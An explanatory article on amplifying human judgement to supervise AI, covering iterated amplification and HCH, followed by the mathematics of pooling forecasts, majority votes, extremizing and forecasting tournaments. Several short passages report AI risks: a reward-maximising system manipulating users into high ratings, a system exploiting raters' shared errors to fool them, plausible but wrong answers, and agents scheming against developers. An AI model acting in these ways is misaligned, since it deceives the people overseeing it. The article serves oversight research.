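# Amplifying human judgement to supervise AI, and the experiments on whether groups outperform individuals

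## Why supervising AI may need better judgement than one person has

In AI safety research, amplification is any procedure that combines many units of judgement (people, or people with AI helpers) to answer questions better than one unit could alone. Its purpose is to supervise AI systems, which may produce work that no single person can check, such as a plan for a city's transport or a defence of a large computer network. A combined judge might still reach a sound verdict on that work, which developers could then use to train and test the system. Whether this would succeed depends partly on the older question of when a group of people outperforms the individuals in it.

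Much of AI training depends on human judgements of a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Developers also use human judgements for many of their checks on finished models. The method fails when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because training then rewards whatever looks good. This can happen without any intent to deceive. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best, and an advanced system could give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

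Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well people do at this kind of checking. They had 416 online raters judge 3,957 items from eight collections of safety-relevant tasks, which included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, catching deceptive answers and checking facts. Each verdict was the most common answer among three raters. These verdicts were right on 62.5% of the items, but even with three people judging, they were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got wrong. The study kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the set is harder than everyday work. Items that a model gets wrong are probably hard for people too, but they are also the items on which a supervisor matters most.

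*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists four reasons why people fail at such judgements. People have biases, and direct questions tend to draw out fast intuition rather than slow thought. They lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, takes both medicine and law, and some questions need more fields than any one person has mastered. They have limited capacity to work through a large problem. And sometimes the right answer depends on a community, such as how much of a stranger's investment a person ought to pay back in a trust game. No single way of combining people's judgements addresses all four. Averaging many opinions helps against a bias only if people do not all share it. Bringing in specialists helps with missing knowledge, and splitting a problem into parts helps with its size.

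Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks where unaided human judgement is not good enough. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Most of this work remains experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

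### Iterated amplification, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) was the first paper to work out the idea in detail. It starts from the training signal, which measures how well a learning system is doing. A program can compute this signal for the board game Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Neither source is available for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy. A person might judge the results after watching an economy for several years, but a system would learn very slowly from such late feedback.

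One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitates human opinion about the designs would inherit the weaknesses of that opinion, and a model that learns from how transit systems turn out would wait about ten years for each new piece of data. Iterated amplification goes another way:

1. A person splits the question. Which design is more useful? Which costs more? What could go wrong with each?
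2. Helpers answer the parts. The helpers are copies of one AI model, and each copy sees its own sub-question.
3. The person reads the answers and combines them into a verdict. This takes value judgements as well as facts, for instance about which risks the city is willing to accept.
4. Developers train the model to give the same verdict directly, from the question alone, without the splitting. This step is distillation: training one fast AI model to imitate the answers of a slow amplified judge.
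5. The improved model becomes the helper in the next round.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and the model learns to answer only the questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can delegate them and answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. For example, the model can eventually answer "Which design costs more?" well because it learned in earlier rounds to estimate the costs of construction, maintenance and disruption separately. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model *M*. The method repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

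If the imitation were perfect, the number of people the model stands in for would grow fast. Suppose the model begins as a faithful copy of one person, who always asks three sub-questions. After one round it stands in for four people, the person at the top and three helpers. After two rounds it stands in for 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and after ten rounds for 88,573. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will eventually approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert. Training keeps only the questions and answers, not the way the questions were split, so the model may reach the same verdict as the team by quite different reasoning.

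Two years earlier, in January 2016, Paul Christiano had described the ideal that this loop approximates. In it, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that always gives the answer Hugh himself would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as his most precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build the ideal, so he also defined versions that replace the perfect machine with an ordinary predictor. In one, traders in a prediction market bet on what the person will say after consulting that same market. These versions cannot be more capable than the predictor or traders they rely on, and Christiano wrote that he did not know whether they would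 even match them.

The training loop resembles the one behind AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by searching ahead from its own guesses and then learning to guess what the search would find. Unlike Go, which has a winner, the transit question has no external score. Christiano and colleagues keep the person in the loop because the standard for a good answer exists only in how that person splits questions and weighs the replies.

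The experiments tested the loop without people, on five algorithmic puzzles. A hand-written program split each question into smaller ones. In one puzzle, the model sees a fixed reshuffling of 64 items and must work out where a given item lands after, say, 40 repetitions. The program splits this into 20 repetitions, followed by 20 more from where the item landed. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a comparison model that was given the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

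So the loop can be stable, and learning to split questions can be far easier than learning to answer them. But Christiano and colleagues say that the puzzles don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. According to OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), people would need to be able to name the smaller components of a given piece of a task and do the smallest pieces themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

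### Capability and intent

The strategy rests on two separate claims. The capability claim is that a person who coordinates several helpers answers better than one helper would alone. The intent claim is that the combined judge, and the model that learns from it, keep trying to do what the person wants. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the goal of Christiano's programme as assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and that "only try to help their operators", which requires both claims to hold. A team of expert consultants who quietly favour a contractor they used to work for would meet the capability claim but not the intent claim. If a committee of honest citizens could not estimate a construction budget, it would fail on capability despite its good intent.

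Christiano and colleagues require only that a model be capable enough for several copies working together to do better than one, even if they collaborate inefficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that a human team would struggle to divide among people working at the same time. Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals by a wide margin, as evidence that coordination can help.

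The gains might not continue. Each round has to gain more from coordination than it loses in imitation, and in the puzzle experiments the model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified judge it copied. Mistakes in sub-answers can also make the final verdict wrong. If a verdict needs three sub-answers and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only about 86% of the time. In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano thought this problem looked less tractable than the others in his programme.

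Existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each of the smallest sub-tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) disputes this for AI safety research, where a sub-task may be to decide how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming against its developers. Experts disagree about such questions, and splitting them further may not help. If that is right, supervision needs groups both to divide large questions and to pool several people's opinions on the parts that cannot be divided further.

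The intent claim can fail at either stage of the loop. The helpers may steer the person, or the trained model may learn something other than the person's aims. The risk depends heavily on how the model learns. In the puzzles it only copied answers, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would turn the amplified judge's verdicts into a reward for the model to maximise. They also describe how maximising an imperfect reward goes wrong. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

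Experiments on people mainly provide evidence about capability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues for studies in which people play every role, including those that AI systems will take later. Machine learning systems in 2019 could not argue realistically about value-laden questions, but people could, so researchers could study how human judges cope without waiting for better models. Such studies can show whether splitting a question, pooling opinions or hearing two sides leads to better answers. They can also test part of the intent claim, because experimenters can pay some participants to mislead and see whether the procedure catches them, as some experiments on dividing questions have done. But they cannot show whether a neural network inherits the aims of the judge it imitates. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model have an advantage over human teams because the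 copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, and so have no politics or conflicting preferences. This assumes the intent claim, which experiments on people cannot confirm.

### What the group has to beat

Even if we consider only capability, "the group beat the individual" can mean quite different things. Suppose ten people each spend an hour forecasting a new rail line's passenger numbers for its first year, and a researcher averages their forecasts.

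The easiest benchmark for a group to beat is its average member. If ten people each make a forecast, some will be too high and others too low, so averaging the forecasts partly cancels the errors. Measured by squared error, the averaged forecast can never do worse than the ten people do on average. Beating this benchmark is therefore nearly guaranteed by arithmetic, and does little to show whether a supervisor should consult ten people or find one good forecaster.

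One good judge is harder for a group to beat, but the comparison is fair only if the researcher picks that person beforehand. Someone always turns out to have scored best, and may just have been lucky. If 100 people each guess ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right is about two in three, and that person's next ten guesses are no more likely to be right than anyone else's. Forecasting skill persists to some degree, so past scores can identify strong forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found prediction markets and polls equally good at spotting elite forecasters, and advised managers to use small, select crowds. In practice, a small group of strong forecasters may therefore judge better than either one person or a large crowd.

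A group may also do better simply because it spends more time. Ten people who work for an hour each spend ten hours in total, and one person with ten hours could read the planning documents, look up comparable lines and correct a first guess. If that person does as well as the group, the benefit came from the extra labour and not from combining people. Iterated amplification could still work if so, because it does not require efficiency and the questions it is meant for would take one person more than a working life. But unless an experimenter compares the group with one person given the same total time, they cannot tell whether the method of combining people contributed anything.

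The last opponent is a domain expert, here a transport economist who forecasts ridership. Much of the hope for amplification depends on this comparison, because the supervised AI system may know more about its subject than any of its judges. If a group of amateurs beats only other amateurs, that does not show it could check a specialist's work.

Some of these distinctions disappear in the idealised tree. All the members of HCH are copies of one person, so the average member and the best member are the same, and the only question is whether the tree beats a single copy. Real groups contain people of unequal skill, so a published finding that a group beat "individuals" may refer to any of the four. Some findings instead compare two ways of using many people. *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article about a large geopolitical prediction contest, describes how the winning team outperformed the simple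 average of the crowd.

### Why forecasting became a test

To test whether a combined judge is better than one person, researchers need questions that are hard to answer now but will have an undisputed answer later. Forecasting provides such questions, such as asking in March whether a government will fall by June. Individuals, teams and algorithms can all answer the same question at the same time, and researchers can then score the answers against the outcome without having to assess the reasoning behind them.

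Forecasts of this sort also require the kind of thinking that supervision needs. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from plentiful data, from judgmental forecasting, which people resort to for rare events and for predicting what others will do. Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was building a forecasting tool at the time, noted that many decisions can be restated as pairs of forecasts. Whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, depends on the revenue expected with and without the campaign. The transit question can be restated the same way, and Christiano and colleagues included likely usage among its sub-questions. They also gave long-term prediction as an example of a task for which no human can supply the training signal.

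Ought had another reason, based on how machine learning worked in 2020. Language models learned mostly by imitation, which would probably not take them far beyond human ability. Learning from rewards needed fast feedback, which long-range forecasts do not give. Ought therefore expected that doing better than people would require unproven methods, such as debate or dividing questions into parts, and it called the automation of forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". However, the forecasts that make good experiments resolve soon, while supervision has to deal with many questions that resolve late or never, which limits how far the results apply to supervision.

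Two scores are standard for probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Some studies add the squared difference for the opposite outcome, (0.3 − 0)², which doubles the score to 0.18, so Brier scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. In base 2, the 70% forecast scores about −0.51.

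| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Brier score, summed over both outcomes | Log score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.62 | −3.32 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.96 | −6.64 |

Both scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true odds.

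The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster lowers a probability from 10% to 1% and the event then happens, the Brier score rises by only 0.17, while the log score doubles in size. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. A few reckless forecasts can therefore dominate an average log score. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment inspired by iterated amplification, in which one group of forecasters had an average log score of about −0.5 and another about −4. The organisers roughly equated the first average with giving 70% to an event that happens, and the second with giving it about 5%.

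## The mathematics of pooling estimates, and where its gains stop

Pooling means combining separate estimates of the same quantity into one by a fixed rule, such as the mean, the median or a majority vote. It is the simplest form of amplification, because the judges never need to meet or see each other's reasoning. Simple algebra shows why pooling works and why adding more judges eventually stops helping.

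### Error and spread

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe estimate how many passengers a new rail line will carry each day, and the true number turns out to be 50,000.

| | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 100 | 196 |
| Ben | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 70 | 400 | 256 |
| Average | 54 | 168 | 152 |

The mean estimate, 54, misses by 4, so its squared error is 16. That is exactly 168 − 152, and the same relation holds for any set of estimates:

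squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The identity follows from splitting each person's error into two parts. If *T* is the truth, *m* the mean and *x* a person's estimate, then *x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*). Squaring this and averaging over the people gives the spread, plus (*m* − *T*)², plus a multiple of the average of *x* − *m*. That average is zero because differences above and below a mean cancel. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the mean.

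Because the spread is never negative, the mean never does worse than the individual estimates do on average, and it does better whenever they differ. The same holds for Brier scores.

The identity doesn't guarantee that the group beats its best member, and here Ben does better, with a squared error of 4. The group does worse if all three people are too optimistic, say with estimates of 60, 72 and 90. The spread is still 152, and the mean's squared error of 576 still beats the average member's 728, but Ana's is only 100. Measured in passengers, averaging gains nothing. The mean misses by 24,000, and so do the three people on average, because errors cancel only when estimates fall on both sides of the truth. The mean beats the average member on squared error only because squaring penalises Chloe's large miss so heavily.

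Seeking disagreement for its own sake doesn't help either. If Dev joins the original three with a wild guess of 10, the spread triples from 152 to 477. But the average squared error rises more, from 168 to 526, so the squared error of the mean goes up from 16 to 49.

Experiments must therefore establish how often groups beat their best members. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) finds ample published evidence that crowds beat their average member and some evidence that they beat their best member. He also cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the mean or median forecast often had only a modest advantage over that of a forecaster picked at random.

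### Private and shared error

The identity applies to one set of estimates after the truth is known. To decide in advance how many judges to consult, a supervisor needs to know how similar their mistakes will be. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors that average zero over many questions and have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they always make the same mistake. The variance of the mean adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and divides the total by *n*²:

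variance of the mean = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The part *r*σ² comes from errors the judges share. It does not depend on *n*, so consulting more judges cannot reduce it. The remaining (1 − *r*)σ² comes from each judge's private error, and averaging divides it by *n*. The table gives the fraction of one judge's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
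|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten judges cuts the variance to 37% of a single judge's, and adding ninety more only lowers it to 31%. The formula also implies that *n* correlated judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.3.

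A supervisor with ten similarly trained raters therefore gains little from an eleventh. Someone who makes different mistakes helps more, even if that person is less accurate. For example, averaging seven independent judges with twice the error variance would leave 2/7 (29%) of a single original rater's variance, less than the 30% left by an unlimited crowd whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.3.

People can make correlated errors without talking to each other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways, and that social influence can strengthen the correlation. An AI system could exploit these shared errors if it learned to give answers that fool most raters in the same way.

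The formula leaves out bias, because it assumes errors average zero. If everyone overestimates ridership by 20,000 on every line, the mean is 20,000 too high however many people contribute. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found evidence of this limit when they applied many pooling methods to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. They separated three sources of improvement: less bias, less noise and better use of the forecasters' information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods gained from all three.

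### Majority votes

For questions with two possible answers, a group can vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now known as his jury theorem. It assumes that one answer is correct, that every voter has the same chance *p* of choosing it, and that the voters err independently. If *p* is above 50%, the majority in a group with an odd number of voters is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches zero.

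| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Each figure for eleven voters is the sum of the chances that exactly six, seven, and so on up to eleven of them are right.

Whether a majority vote helps on a question depends on each person's chance of getting that question right, not on their average across all questions. In a test where each person has an 80% chance on seven questions out of ten and a 20% chance on the other three, which mislead most people, each person scores 62% on average. If the theorem applied to that average, a huge crowd would score almost 100%. But the crowd would get the seven ordinary questions right and the three misleading ones wrong, for a score of 70%. A majority vote of eleven people already comes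 within half a percentage point of that, so a larger crowd would gain almost nothing.

Checking an AI system's mistakes may often be like answering the three misleading questions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, majority votes of three raters were usually wrong on the items the AI model had got wrong. If a typical rater was more likely to be wrong than right on most of those items, adding raters would have made the verdicts worse. The votes would not have revealed the problem, because agreement between judges is evidence of a correct answer only if each judge is right more often than chance, as Berger and colleagues point out.

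Dependence between voters also limits a majority's accuracy. Suppose eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, but on half of all questions they all take their answer from the same news article, which is also right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 68% of the time, compared with 75% if the voters always answered independently. Even an unlimited crowd would reach only 80%, because it would still be right only 60% of the time on the questions where everyone copies the article.

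Majority voting is still a strong method in many settings. Berger and colleagues describe it as surprisingly hard to beat consistently, because it has no weights to estimate and so cannot fit them to noise in past data.

### Pooling probabilities

A vote discards how sure each person is. If people give probabilities instead, three common ways to combine them are to take the mean, take the median, or average their log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. For yes-or-no questions, as Douven notes, averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the two results so that they add up to 100%.

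For example, forecasts of 60%, 80% and 99% correspond to odds of 1.5, 4 and 99. Their product is 594, whose cube root is 8.4. Odds of 8.4 to 1 are a probability of 89%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 99% | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 60%, 80%, 99.9% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 20%, 80%, 90% | 63% | 80% | 68% |

Averaging probabilities treats forecasts of 99% and 99.9% almost alike, although the second implies a tenth of the risk of being wrong. Averaging log-odds preserves that difference, which helps if the forecaster has good grounds for such confidence and does harm if the forecaster is reckless. A single forecast of 100% pushes the pooled log-odds forecast to 100%, whatever the other forecasters think. The median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are, which protects it from reckless forecasters but also discards the expertise of those with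 good reason to be confident.

The mean has another weakness near the ends of the scale. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an event whose best possible forecast is 99%. A forecast can be at most one percentage point too high but up to 99 points too low, so the mean of many forecasts is too close to 50%. The median does not have this problem if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction, but in a small group it depends more than the mean does on who happens to take part.

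*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) tested averaging log-odds after adjusting each forecast for systematic over- or underconfidence. Compared with a simple average of the probabilities, this method improved the Brier score by 26.7% and gave a better forecast on 86% of the problems.

### Why pooled forecasts are too timid

Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the average of their forecasts tends to be too close to the middle. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate why in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2016), using a basket that contains one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters must estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each sees one flip land heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does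 so half the time, so each forecaster correctly says 2/3.

If both forecasters saw the same flip, the correct pooled forecast is also 2/3. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice. A fair coin does that only a quarter of the time, so the correct forecast is 4/5. The average is 2/3 in both cases. If ten forecasters each saw a different flip land heads, the average would still be 2/3, but the correct forecast would be 99.9%.

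The fault here lies in the averaging. Each forecaster rightly allows for what they do not know, but together the forecasters know more than any one of them. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal because it does not behave as if it combines the forecasters' information.

The usual correction is extremizing, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues use the formula

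*t*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. If *a* is 1, nothing changes, and larger values make the forecast more extreme. In the coin example, *a* = 2 turns 2/3 into exactly 4/5, the correct forecast for two separate flips. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%.

Baron and colleagues tested which values of *a* work in practice, using data from the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events with almost 2,000 participants. They split the forecasters on each question into two groups by how highly they rated their own expertise, then found the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score over 80 questions.

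| Forecasters | Pooling rule | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less extremizing than the mean, as expected if only the mean is affected by the squeeze at the ends of the scale. But the median still needed some, which supports the explanation based on missing information. People with less expertise needed more extremizing, presumably because they knew they were missing more. The improvements are somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured the scores. However, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*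 (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also reports good results for a pooling formula with only one adjustable parameter, which beat several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

### How extremizing backfires

Extremizing assumes that the forecasters know different things. Suppose ten people all read the same report and each correctly concludes that an event has a probability of 2/3. Extremizing with *a* = 2.5 raises their pooled estimate to 85%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.222 to 0.256, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

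The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model the evidence on a question as a pool of many small pieces, some for and some against. Each forecaster sees the same amount of the pool, and any two of them share a fraction λ of their evidence. If each forecaster sees only a small part of the pool, the best multiplier is about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)λ), applied on a scale very similar to log-odds. The same formula, with correlation in place of overlap, gives the number of independent judges that a correlated group is worth. For ten forecasters, the multiplier is 10 if they share no evidence, 2.7 if they share 30% of it, and 1 if they share all of it.

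On this basis, the researchers recommend more extremizing for large and diverse groups, and less for people who work together or share sources. They also recommend more for experts, whereas Baron and colleagues found that people with higher self-rated expertise needed less. The two results may be compatible. In the model, better-informed forecasters need more extremizing if the overlap in their information stays the same. But people who each know most of the available evidence must share much of it, which lowers the multiplier.

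Pushing a forecast away from 50% can also be a mistake when the event is rare. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%. Each one's evidence has raised the odds of rain from the usual 1:9 to 3:7, which multiplies them by about 3.9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the weather, someone who had both would multiply the odds by 3.9 twice and arrive at 62%. The standard formula with *a* = 2 instead lowers the forecast to 16%.

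Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing as a move away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give without any special evidence. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging counts it once per forecaster and pulls the result too far towards it. Evidence forecasters share has the opposite effect, because it makes their reports seem to contain more new information than they do. With enough overlap, the best pooled forecast can be closer to the base rate than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider overlap common, because experts often have similar training and statistical models often pick up similar features of their data.

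Overconfidence is another reason to be cautious about making pooled forecasts more extreme. In some later data, Baron and colleagues found that the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were already much too extreme.

In the coin example, nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same flip. Tournament organisers can get round this by fitting *a* to earlier questions with known outcomes. A supervisor whose questions never resolve has no such record and would have to judge how much people's information overlaps another way, such as by asking them what their answers are based on.

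### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these methods can correct a group's answer when the question misleads most of its members. If the average forecast is on the wrong side, extremizing moves it further from the truth. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can select a minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

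The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who know about Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered because they can see why others would be misled. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular. When people are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the majority says yes by more than predicted, so the rule agrees with the majority.

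Weighting votes by confidence would not achieve this, as Prelec and colleagues prove with two idealised questions. In both, each person reasons perfectly from public evidence and one private clue, and knows how likely others are to see each clue if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| | "Philadelphia" | "Columbia" |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
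| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two cases have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions separate the cases because they contain information about how people would vote if the other answer were true.

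The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, with groups of 20 to 51 people. The items covered state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

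A majority vote can amplify a shared bias, as it did with the art prices. Expensive works are rare, so a person who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses that it is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each vote reflected the same knowledge that most art is cheap, so the majority vote counted that knowledge many times, much as averaging repeats the base rate in Phoenix. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

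The rule's gains depend heavily on the questions. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals, where every item named the state's most populous city, which people can easily mistake for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia. On general knowledge it reduced errors by only 14%, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. People mostly predicted that others' answers to these questions would split nearly evenly, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority. The improvement would probably be smaller still on a set with few misleading questions.

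The proof that the rule selects the best answer assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners, and "best" means best given the evidence they have. If nobody knows that the capital is Harrisburg, the predictions cannot reveal it. The rule may also fail when a false rumour has spread further than people realise, because the false answer can then be more popular than predicted. Respondents who want a particular answer to win can help it by predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers and accurate predictions.

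The rule works even on questions whose answers will never be observed, such as what would have happened under a different policy, whereas a prediction market needs a known outcome to pay out. Supervisors of AI face many questions like this. But the rule needs some judges who understand both the right answer and why the others will miss it, and there may be none when the work is beyond everyone in the group.

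## Forecasting tournaments: what pooling, teamwork and selection each add

Pooling rules combine forecasts that people have already made. A supervisor could also improve the forecasts before combining them, by training the forecasters, letting them talk to each other or choosing better ones. The largest test of these methods was a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015.

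In 2010, IARPA asked academics for ways to improve forecasts by "mathematically aggregating many independent judgments" (Washingtonian, *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains*, 2015). Five university-led groups competed, and each recruited its own volunteers. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding all of them except the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*). The tournament recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016).

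### How the experiment worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 participants, of whom 1,593 entered probabilities on a website and 653 traded in prediction markets. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men and the average age was 36. The two years covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same payment, but public leaderboards rewarded accuracy.

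The project ran an experiment within the tournament. In the first year, it randomly assigned people to one of two short courses or to no training. It also randomly assigned them to one of four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, in a team of up to 25, or in a prediction market. Random assignment let the researchers attribute differences between the groups to the methods rather than to the kinds of people who would have chosen them.

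The project used the Brier score summed over both outcomes, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Each day's forecast counted equally, and a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. For example, if someone gives an event a 60% chance for the first half of the time a question is open and 85% for the second half, and the event happens, their score is the average of 0.32 and 0.045, or about 0.18. This scoring rewards people for finding the right answer early.

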